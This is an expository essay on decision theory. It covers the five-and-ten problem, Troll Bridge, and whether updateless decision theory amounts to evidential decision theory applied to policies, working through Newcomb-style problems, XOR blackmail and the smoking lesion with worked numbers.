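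The calculation resembles a game played in rounds. Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that we can treat a statement as provable in a given round if it was true in every earlier round. When choosing between the two bills, the agent looks for an action that provably yields $10, and it checks the $5 first.

| Round | "If I take the $5, I get $10" true so far? | "If I take the $10, I get $10" true so far? | Agent takes |
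|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, as there are no earlier rounds | Yes, as there are no earlier rounds | $5 |
| 1 | No | Yes | $10 |
| 2 | No | Yes | $10 |

In round 0, the agent takes the $5 and gets only $5, which refutes the first statement. The second statement survives because its condition, that the agent takes the $10, was false. The agent therefore takes the $10 in round 1 and gets $10. It makes the same choice in every later round, and this settled choice is its actual action.

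Modal UDT still needs proofs, which makes it hard to use in a world with chance events. It also does badly when others try to prove things about it. Suppose Omega fills the box in Newcomb's problem only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will take one box. The agent then cannot prove what any of its actions yields, so it takes the default action its designer gave it.

### Random exploration

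An agent that uses probabilities could follow the chicken rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes two stronger versions. The agent could take any action whose probability falls below some small number ε, or it could explore by acting at random with probability ε. Each action then has a reasonable chance of happening, so the agent can calculate its expected payoff given that action and learn from trying it.

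Suppose the agent chooses between the bills many times, and with probability ε = 0.01 it explores by letting a coin flip decide which one to take. It starts out 90% sure that the $10 bill always pays nothing, and gives the other 10% to the bill always paying $10, so it values the bill at $1 and normally takes the $5. But exploration makes it take the $10 in 0.5% of rounds. The first time this happens, it learns that the bill always pays $10. From then on it takes the $10 except in the 0.5% of rounds when exploration makes it take the $5, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per round. A smaller ε would reduce this cost, but the agent would take longer to discover its mistake.

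In a single choice, exploration makes the expected payoff well defined but doesn't correct it. This agent would still value the $10 at $1 and would most likely take the $5.

Even with repetition, an agent learns from exploration only what happens when it explores, which can differ from what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs a copy of an agent that normally takes both boxes and explores by taking one box with probability 0.001. If the agent and its copy explore independently, the copy has only a 0.1% chance of taking one box even when the agent does. The expected payoff of one-boxing is therefore 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, while two-boxing is worth $2,000, so the agent keeps taking both. If they used the same random numbers, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000.

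A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested random choices. Slepnev replied that the copies' randomness would have to be correlated, which he considered unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Independent exploration thus pushes an evidential agent towards CDT's verdicts, and some arguments that the two theories agree rely on this effect.

Exploring whole policies is harder still. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that explores only after seeing tails learns that paying costs $100. It could discover by trial that paying is the better policy only if it picked a policy before the toss and Omega based its prediction on that policy.

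There are also far more policies than acts. An agent with 20 possible observations and two actions after each has 40 responses to try but 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. If it explores 1% of the time by picking a policy at random, it tries any particular policy about once in 105 million rounds.

### Learning about one's own behaviour

Logical induction lets an agent be uncertain about its own choice without a special rule. Garrabrant and colleagues designed its betting market so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

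An agent with such beliefs can know its own code without knowing its output, just as we can estimate the product of two large numbers before multiplying them. It might give itself a 60% chance of taking the $10, based on what it did in similar cases. Conditional expectations are then defined for both bills, because the agent hasn't yet deduced which one it will take.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make these expectations accurate, so the agent must still explore, or traders can hold down its estimate for the better action. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski points out that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after only a little thought. This is a problem for an agent that must decide quickly, and for anyone who hopes to use those early beliefs as an updateless agent's prior.

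### Troll Bridge

An agent with any of these repairs still evaluates an action by supposing that it takes that action and working out what follows. *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which this method leads to a bad choice even though the agent follows the chicken rule. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

A troll lives under a bridge. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely and 0 if it stays put, but if it crosses for a "dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone thinks, crossing is safe, and a program that crossed without reasoning about anything would get 10.

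An agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10 and otherwise stays put. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that B is provable but the agent crosses anyway. Then Peano arithmetic must also prove that crossing yields 10. Crossing can't yield both, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent's code and the proof it acted on can be checked within Peano arithmetic, which therefore also proves that the agent does cross. Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if B is provable, B is true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem B is provable, and the agent doesn't cross.

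This agent's refusal is understandable, since it crosses only if it can prove that crossing is safe, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. An agent following EDT also refuses, even though it should be able to treat an explosion as a small risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

Suppose this agent crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it compares the expected payoffs conditional on each action, and stays if they are equal. It is certain of anything that it can prove. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The argument then runs as follows:

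1. Suppose B is provable, so that the agent is certain of it.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway.
3. It can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected payoff. Given B, crossing is worth −10, and staying is worth 0.
4. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
5. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.

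By Löb's theorem, B is provable. The agent therefore expects −10 if it crosses, and does not cross. It may still think its logic is very probably sound. But conditional on crossing, it is certain that something has gone wrong, and EDT uses only the conditional probability. The agent would give up the chance of gaining 10 to avoid any loss from an explosion, even a millionth of a unit.

The same thing can happen with the two bills if a troll burns the $10 bill whenever the agent takes it because of the chicken rule. By the same steps, the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5. The chicken rule prevents the original spurious proof but makes this new one possible.

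Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. An agent that crosses only when it explores will then see the bridge blow up every time. Demski considers a learning agent that explores but doesn't reason about proofs. It may never learn to cross, but if it starts out optimistic, it can cross and keep crossing. An agent that reasons logically eventually finds the proof, whatever it believed at first. Demski claims that even a logical inductor that had crossed safely many times would stop crossing once it discovered the argument. He omits the proof of this claim, so it is less well supported than the other results.

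### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think the agent reasons well. One reader summarizes the agent's argument roughly as follows: if I crossed, I would have proved that crossing was a good idea and therefore proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The bridge would then blow up, so I should not cross.

Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proofs might reasonably refuse to cross. He finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares the case to the smoking lesion. An inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. In both cases the agent avoids an act because the act is a sign of a fault, even though it doesn't cause the fault.

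Another commenter thinks an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is faulty and expect an explosion, but that the agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause. This is the causal decision theorist's usual complaint about EDT, and Demski says his usual defences of EDT don't work here.

The disagreement is partly about whether the argument is circular. Demski imagines a chess player who could win by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only bad players do that, and that a bad player would bungle the rest of the attack, so she should avoid the move. After a long exchange, Demski concedes that it can be sensible to treat a foolish-looking move as evidence that one will play badly afterwards. It isn't sensible if the move looks foolish only because one expects to play badly after making it. He thinks the EDT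 agent at the bridge makes this mistake, because it has no independent reason to think crossing is a bad idea.

The troll in the EDT version punishes the agent for its reasons and not for what it does, so a defender of refusing could object that it is unfair. The original troll checks only whether the agent crosses and whether arithmetic is consistent, and it also works if the agent gives zero probability only to statements that Peano arithmetic refutes. If such an agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero, Peano arithmetic has proved that it won't cross. Peano arithmetic can also verify that such a proof makes the agent cross, so the arithmetic is inconsistent.

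With the original troll, any agent that crosses gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent, whatever its reasons for crossing. So an evidential decision theorist who defends one-boxing by arguing that one-boxers end up richer will find it hard to defend refusing to cross. By that standard, the agent that refuses makes a mistake, even though each step in its reasoning is valid.

One reader suggests that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before it had time to form reliable beliefs. Another reader doubts that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only a limited number of proofs. Demski thinks that versions of the theorem for proofs of bounded length would cover such an agent, though with extra assumptions.

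### What would follow from a false mathematical statement?

Intervention avoids these problems. If we set the agent's action to "take the $10" in a model of the two bills, the model returns $10, whatever the agent believes about itself. At the bridge, setting the action to "cross" doesn't change whether arithmetic is consistent or the agent's probability of crossing, so crossing looks as safe as it is.

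The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the model. Demski and Garrabrant contrast agents that act on the world from outside with embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. An embedded agent's action is the behaviour of some transistors or neurons, and a detailed physical description doesn't identify it as a single variable that one could set. Soares and Fallenstein add that a model simple enough to contain such a variable may leave out important facts, such as whether a long calculation will make the machine overheat.

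The choice of model can determine what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. If the model has a separate variable for each program's action and the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. If one variable for the shared algorithm determines both actions, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

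An agent can't always build the right model by looking for copies of itself. The other program might be written in a different language, or it might do what the agent does only 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the second case, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but the agent will calculate these values only if its model includes the link between the two programs.

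Setting the output of an algorithm also means supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true. Suppose a program returns 5, and we ask what would be true if it returned 10. Presumably a program that doubles its output would return 20, and 2 + 2 would still be 4. But the program returns 5 because each step of its calculation leads to the next, so at least one of those steps would have to come out differently. We don't know which one, or what would change in other programs that use the same step. We can't work this out with ordinary logic, because everything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that these questions have meaningful answers.

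A reader of Slepnev's post suggested rejecting an "if I do this, then" statement if there is a shorter proof that the agent won't do it, or that the result holds anyway. Slepnev replied that one could rig a formal system so that the sensible proofs were the long ones. Demski says that Troll Bridge was invented as a counterexample to proposals that rely on proof length.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski defends another approach, in which the agent learns from experience what its actions lead to. Its expectations have to be accurate for the actions it takes, but they needn't agree with everything it can prove about the actions it doesn't take. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges safely could then expect to cross this one safely too. Demski accepts that this means giving up the idea that an agent can rely on logical implication to work out what would happen if it acted differently.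 He thinks any solution to Troll Bridge requires giving up something similar.

### What can an evidential reasoner use?

An EDT agent can use the chicken rule, exploration, or logical induction, because with any of them it still chooses by conditioning on its action. It can also start with high estimates for untried actions, much as modal UDT considers the best outcomes first. With enough repetition, these measures can keep it from persistently taking the $5 in the ordinary problem.

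An evidential agent can't use intervention, because that would replace conditioning. It also can't use Demski's learned expectations while remaining certain of everything it can prove. If it is certain that crossing yields −10, its expected payoff conditional on crossing must be −10, however many bridges it has crossed. It must either refuse to cross or be less than certain of the conclusion of a valid proof.

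The theorems on self-trust by Demski and colleagues concern agents that evaluate actions by conditional expectations, but they don't remove the difficulty. They establish when an agent will want to keep its way of choosing, not whether it chooses well. For example, an agent that wrongly expects to gain nothing from taking the $10 has no reason to modify itself to take it.

An updateless agent that conditions on its policy must also estimate how well it would do under policies it will almost certainly never follow, even if its prior gives every policy a positive probability. No amount of experience with single acts is guaranteed to correct those estimates.

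## Is updateless decision theory just evidential decision theory applied to policies?

To compare policies, an updateless agent has to suppose that it has each one in turn. Demski and colleagues write this supposition as a condition, so a policy's value is the agent's expected utility given that it has that policy. If UDT requires nothing more, it is EDT with policies as the options and the prior as the source of the probabilities. On a rival view, the agent has to ask what would follow if its program produced an output that it may not in fact produce, which requires logical counterfactuals. UDT would then be a relative of CDT that intervenes on a mathematical fact instead of a physical act.

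### Two readings of Dai's proposal

Demski and colleagues kept time and causation out of their framework as far as they could, because they associate UDT with "a more evidentialist conception of decision theory". The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* also describes UDT as treating consequences the way EDT does. It suggests that the motive may have been that EDT lets two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they think their decisions are correlated enough, which many people in Dai's circle thought was rational.

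The best-developed version of the rival view is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). They use calculators to illustrate the difference between dependence and mere correlation. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, however far apart they are, because they compute the same sum. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. When an FDT agent supposes that it acts differently, it also supposes changes in whatever depends on the same computation, but it ignores correlations like the one between the colours. An EDT agent takes account of any correlation it believes in.

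Dai's wording in *Towards a New Decision Theory* fits both a counterfactual and an evidential reading. He asks what follows if the program S returns Y "instead of Z", which sounds like a counterfactual. But the agent's calculation uses only a probability distribution over histories for each possible output, and conditional probabilities can supply that.

The formal restatement by McAllister doesn't settle the matter either. It gives a policy f the value

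EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the mathematical intuition's probability that the programs have the histories E if the agent implements f. Any M can be written as a conditional probability. We can give each policy a positive weight q(f), with the weights adding up to 1, and let the joint probability of f and E be q(f) × M(f, E). The probability of E given f is then exactly M(f, E).

The two views differ over where M comes from. On the evidential view, it comes from the same beliefs that the agent uses to predict itself and the world, so averaging M(f, E) over all policies, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to have each one, must give the agent's actual probability for E. On the counterfactual view, the average can differ from that probability, because supposing a policy can mean ignoring some correlations that the agent believes in.

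MacDermott and colleagues had trouble classifying Dai's theory. They use Scott Garrabrant's informal scheme, which sorts decision theories by whether they condition or intervene, whether they update, and whether the agent takes itself to be choosing a physical act or the output of an algorithm. They say Dai meant UDT to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, but they prefer to group it with FDT. UDT and FDT seem to rely on the same notion of dependence, and in cases like the smoking lesion, UDT seems to disagree with EDT applied to policies. They add that the comparison is hard because neither theory has a formal definition.

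Yudkowsky and Soares mention "an evidential version of FDT", in which the agent conditions on the statement that its decision function returns a certain action. They intervene instead, partly because nobody had a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. They also think that conditioning preserves too many correlations.

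### Six theories from two choices

MacDermott and colleagues make the question more precise with mechanised causal graphs. For each variable in an ordinary causal graph, such as the agent's act or the prediction, they add a second variable that fixes how the first responds to its causes. For the act, this second variable is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the policy to both the act and the rule that produces the prediction. In the transparent version, an arrow also runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what is in the box.

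Decision theories differ in two ways. The first is whether they are updateful or updateless. An updateful theory selects an act and conditions on what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory selects a policy and doesn't condition on the observation. The second is how they suppose that an option is taken. An evidential theory conditions on the option, a causal theory intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a "logical-causal" graph, which also has arrows from a computation to everything that depends on its result.

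These choices give six theories. The table shows what each theory maximises and what it recommends in three problems, where a is an act, o is the observation and π is a policy.

| Theory | Maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[u \| a, o] | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[u \| do(a), o], physical causes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
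| Updateful FDT | E[u \| do(a), o], logical causes | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[u \| π] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[u \| do(π)], physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[u \| do(π)], logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Yudkowsky and Soares originally wrote FDT for single acts. Their agent sees x and sets the output of its decision function on input x. They prefer a version that sets the whole policy, and the table shows that version.

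In transparent Newcomb, all three updateless theories recommend taking one box and all three updateful theories recommend taking both, so the recommendation doesn't depend on whether the agent conditions or intervenes.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateful FDT had not appeared in the literature. They construct it by reversing the arrow between the policy and the act in the logical-causal graph, so that setting the act also changes the policy. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, changing the policy also changes the prediction, and the agent takes one box.

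Updateless EDT and FDT agree in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", and say that the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. Agreement in three examples is some evidence for this but doesn't prove it.

The main reason to want updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT is that an FDT agent needs to know what would change if its source code compiled differently everywhere, and nobody can yet say how it could find this out, even in principle. An updateless EDT agent only needs statistics on how agents with different policies fare. But those statistics are harder to collect than statistics on acts, because an agent that finds the large box empty never shows what it would have done if the box had been full. An observer would have to read the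 agent's code or test it in both situations.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT differ in the last column of the table. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. MacDermott and colleagues make the players two programs whose identical source code compiles into the same policy. The agent knows this, but can learn what the policy does only by deciding.

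An updateless EDT agent conditions on its own policy. If its code compiled into a policy of cooperating, its copy's code did too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth $1,000, so the agent cooperates.

An updateless CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact, what its own code compiled into. This cuts the arrow from the source code to its policy and leaves the copy's policy unchanged, as happens when Soares and Fallenstein give each program's action its own variable. Defecting then earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so both programs defect and get $1,000 each.

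An FDT agent instead supposes that the source code compiles differently in every case. Both policies then change together, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

Judging whole policies by the prior doesn't help the CDT agent, because neither player observes anything before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues point out that being updateless makes no difference in any such game against a twin. The agent's problem is that its policy and its copy's have a common cause, but neither affects the other.

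In Newcomb's problem, however, their graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction, so an updateless CDT agent takes one box. If the predictor had instead studied the source code before it was compiled, the prediction would be related to the agent's policy in the same way as the copy's policy is, and an updateless CDT agent would take both boxes. It seems odd that the right choice depends on which stage of the program the predictor studied.

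An EDT agent can ignore this detail. As MacDermott and colleagues observe, evidence about what an agent decides here is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. If the agent's prior includes this correlation, it can benefit from the logical link without a theory of logical causation.

### Conditioning on a policy while still updating

Two theories defined by Everitt and colleagues show that it isn't enough for an agent to condition on its policy. Both theories concern an agent that takes a series of actions over a fixed lifetime and receives a percept, such as the sight of a box's contents, after each one. Each percept e has a utility u(e). Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let π be the agent's policy.

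Action-evidential decision theory treats only the next action as evidence about the next percept:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Policy-evidential decision theory also treats the agent's planned future actions as evidence:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π from the next step on) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Both sums run over the possible percepts e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing to follow π after e. Each theory requires a policy that picks the action with the highest V after every possible history. The two formulas give the same value when only one action remains, but they can differ earlier if the agent's later behaviour is evidence of something that matters now.

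Both formulas condition on h, which is why agents following either theory take both boxes in Newcomb's problem once they have seen the million. So an agent can treat its whole future policy as evidence and still be updateful.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that it usually couldn't, because their theory requires the policy to still be best once it is raining, and the improbable action seldom would be. An updateless agent doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it can plan to leave $1,000 behind if it sees a full box.

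But simply dropping the requirement would bring back the problem with rain. Everitt and colleagues represent a policy by the set of histories in which the agent acts as the policy prescribes. Suppose the probability of rain is 50% and the agent would do something strange in only 1% of rainy histories. The set for the policy of doing it in the rain excludes the other 99% of rainy histories and none of the dry ones. Conditional on that set, the probability of rain falls to about 1%, even though the policy doesn't affect the weather.

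The same representation gives the wrong answer in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, and ignore the small chance that it acts out of character. There are then four equally likely histories:

- Heads, and the agent is a payer: it gains $10,000.
- Heads, and the agent is a refuser: it gains nothing.
- Tails, and the agent pays: it loses $100.
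- Tails, and the agent refuses: it loses nothing.

The agent makes no choice after heads, so both heads histories are consistent with either policy. The histories consistent with paying have an average payoff of (10,000 + 0 − 100)/3 = $3,300, and those consistent with refusing average (10,000 + 0 + 0)/3 = $3,333. Refusing looks better, even though the agent hasn't updated on the coin.

The agent has to condition on being someone who would pay, not just on never having refused. The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues allow this because they treat the policy as a separate variable, with a value even when the agent never gets to act on it. Conditioning on the policy of paying then also excludes the heads histories in which the agent would have refused, which restores the earlier values of $4,950 for paying and nothing for refusing. EDT applied to policies therefore gives UDT's answer here only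 if a policy counts as a fact about the agent that covers what it would do even in situations that never arise.

A similar ambiguity affects interventions. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on a whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next act, so CDT has only one sequential version. Yet MacDermott and colleagues find that CDT and updateless CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem. The results differ because Everitt and colleagues set the agent's actions directly, one after another, and no earlier event depends on those actions, while MacDermott and colleagues set the policy that the predictor responds to.

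### Blackmail by letter

A problem devised by Soares and Fallenstein, known as XOR blackmail, provides the strongest case for treating UDT as a form of EDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies or errs finds out whether the rumour is true and what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

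- The house has termites.
- The agent will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.

The letter contains this explanation. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1% and the letter arrives.

An EDT agent conditions on the letter. If she pays, the house must be free of termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying costs $1,000 and does nothing about termites.

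The table shows what happens under each policy.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing | $10,000 |

An updateless EDT agent evaluates each policy by conditioning her prior on it. Paying costs 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 in expectation, while refusing costs 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. She therefore refuses, without needing the concept of a cause. If the prior probability of termites is t under either policy, refusing saves (1 − t) × $1,000 in expectation, so it is better unless termites are certain.

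The EDT agent goes wrong because conditioning on the letter creates a correlation between her policy and termites. Under the prior, the two are independent. But whether the letter comes depends on both, so once she conditions on its arrival, paying becomes perfect evidence that there are no termites. Updateless EDT avoids the mistake by not conditioning on the letter.

MacDermott and colleagues note that updateful FDT and EDT seem to disagree about this problem. An updateful FDT agent refuses to pay, since setting the output of her decision function doesn't change whether she has termites. The choice between conditioning and logical intervention therefore matters to an agent that has updated on the letter, but not to one that judges policies by the prior.

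Yudkowsky and Soares instead think EDT fails because its agents can't imagine breaking the correlations between their acts and the world. EDT's usual defences appeal to the agent's knowledge of her own inclinations or coming choice. They don't help here, because she pays even if she is certain that she will. Yudkowsky and Soares say the only way to stop her is to lower her probability of paying to zero, so that she can't consider it. That is true of an agent that updates on the letter, but an updateless EDT agent can consider paying and finds that it costs $990 more than refusing.

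Critics of EDT may also have relied on the wrong example. David Lewis used Newcomb's problem to accuse EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory agree with EDT there. Paying the blackmailer is a clearer case of managing the news. The agent pays to have evidence that her house is sound, and an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time.

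In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski says he once thought the diagnosis that fits this case held generally. On that view, an agent's counterfactuals could be as simple as conditional expectations, and the remedy for any bad results was to be updateless. He came to doubt that the question of counterfactuals can be separated from the question of updatelessness after considering transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, who fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full.

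Suppose an agent that learns with a logical inductor plays this game many times. It sees a full box only in rounds when it goes on to take one box, so it becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one. It never observes what happens when it sees a full box and takes both, so a wealthy enough trader can control its estimate of how well that would turn out, as in the five-and-ten problem. The trader can make the agent take one box by betting that taking both would be catastrophic, or make it take both by betting that this would be wonderful. The agent should expect that if it were going to take both, it would not be looking at a full box, but it can't learn this by conditioning on its act after seeing the box.

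Demski then notes that the agent does have the data it needs. It can run its own program on the observation "full box" to find out what it would do, and it can see that in rounds when it would take both, the box is empty. He hadn't turned this into a working method of learning, and he later stopped endorsing the direction he proposed, though he still endorses most of his specific observations. But these data record how the agent fares under each policy, and updateless EDT conditions on policies. The example therefore counts more against conditioning on an act after an observation than against conditioning on a policy.

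The verdict in XOR blackmail depends on the assumption that, under the prior, termites are equally likely whichever policy the agent has. Suppose instead that 1% of people who would pay have termites, compared with 1.2% of people who would refuse, for some unrelated reason. A policy of paying still costs $10,990 in expectation, but refusing now costs $12,000. An updateless EDT agent would therefore pay, even though paying would do nothing to protect her house.

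## When does conditioning on a policy differ from intervening on it?

In the last variant of XOR blackmail, an updateless EDT agent pays because people who would pay have termites slightly less often than people who would refuse. This may be because anxious people are more willing to pay blackmailers and also inspect their houses more often. If an agent judges policies by its prior, conditioning on a policy and intervening on it can disagree only when a hidden factor, such as anxiety in this example, influences both which policy the agent has and how well the agent fares.

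Let s stand for such a factor, which the policy itself does not affect. An agent that conditions on a policy π weights each possible s by P(s | π), while an agent that intervenes weights it by P(s). The values they give to π therefore differ by

Σ [P(s | π) − P(s)] × E[u | s, π],

where the sum runs over the possible values of s. The difference is zero if the policy carries no information about s. It is also zero if s makes no difference to utility once the policy is fixed, because the terms in square brackets add up to zero.

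The prisoner's dilemma with a copy also has a common cause, since the shared source code determines both players' policies. An agent that conditions on its policy cooperates and earns $1,000,000, which many people count in favour of conditioning. But when the common cause is a disease, most people think that intervening gives the right answer. The graph of physical causes is much the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide when to condition.

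### A lesion behind the policy

The standard example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such cases as medical Newcomb problems, in which a disease and a behaviour have a common cause and neither causes the other.

The numbers in this version are invented for illustration. 80% of agents whose policy is to smoke whenever somebody offers them a cigarette have the lesion, compared with 20% of agents whose policy is to abstain. The two policies are equally common, so half of all agents have the lesion. Smoking adds 1,000 to an agent's payoff and the lesion subtracts 100,000.

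| Policy | Value when the agent conditions | Value when the agent intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1,000 − 0.8 × 100,000 = −79,000 | 1,000 − 0.5 × 100,000 = −49,000 |
| Abstain | −0.2 × 100,000 = −20,000 | −0.5 × 100,000 = −50,000 |

An updateless EDT agent abstains, and an updateless CDT agent smokes. With these payoffs, conditioning favours abstaining even if the correlation is weak, as long as the lesion is more than one percentage point more common among smokers. Judging by the prior doesn't help here the way it did with the blackmailer's letter, because the prior already includes the correlation.

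Everitt and colleagues restate the smoking lesion problem using the parasite toxoplasma, because smoking is now known to cause lung cancer. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and half of all agents carry it. When handed a kitten, 80% of carriers pet it, as do 20% of non-carriers. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Under EDT, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth −2. Under CDT, petting is worth −4 and not petting is worth −5.

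In an extended version of the problem, the agent first chooses whether to see a doctor, who cures the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. If the agent doesn't go, it is certain to meet a kitten when healthy but has only a 20% chance when infected. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence values staying away at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. An agent that also treats its future policy as evidence values staying away at −3.5, so it doesn't go. It plans not to pet the kitten and takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy, even though it may never meet one.

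The figure of −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten must still answer yes or no, though the answer has no consequences, and the model gives each answer a probability of one half. Everitt and colleagues represent a policy by the histories consistent with it, so the policy of always answering "no" excludes half the histories in which the agent falls ill this way. If we remove this choice, staying away has a value of −5.1 under the same method, and the agent sees the doctor.

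The result is more secure if a policy counts as a fact about the agent, as it had to in counterfactual mugging. Only 20% of agents that wouldn't pet a kitten have the parasite, so skipping the doctor is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, compared with −4 for seeing the doctor. An updateless EDT agent therefore skips the doctor. But its policy doesn't affect whether it is infected. If half of all agents are infected whatever policy they adopt, those that skip the doctor and don't pet lose 5 on average, so the agent would do better to see the doctor.

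### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT against these cases comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed it in the early 1980s. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists its key ideas, beginning with the claim that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and that the agent knows this. Applied to smoking, the argument runs as follows:

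1. The lesion can make an agent smoke only by changing what it believes or wants, for example by giving it an urge to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether it has the urge. This feeling is the "tickle" that gives the defence its name.
3. Among agents with the same urge, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it.
4. Once the agent has taken its urge into account, its choice tells it nothing more about the lesion.
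5. The lesion is then equally likely whether the agent conditions on smoking or on abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking.

Suppose an agent feels the urge to smoke, and 80% of agents who feel it have the lesion. Smoking is then worth 1,000 − 80,000 = −79,000, and abstaining is worth −80,000. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but once the agent knows it has the urge, abstaining doesn't make the lesion any less likely.

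An agent that judges by its prior can still use this defence, even though it doesn't update on its urge. It can treat the urge as a possible observation and consider policies such as "smoke if I feel the urge". The lesion then affects what the agent observes but not which policy it has, so conditioning on the policy leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, and the agent smokes. A hidden factor causes trouble only if it influences the policy other than through the agent's observations.

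An agent's motives at the start of deliberation may not settle what it will do. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes a version of the tickle defence for this case. The agent calculates how good each act is, leans towards one, and then recalculates, taking this leaning into account. As it learns more about where its deliberation is heading, the act itself should give it less and less new information.

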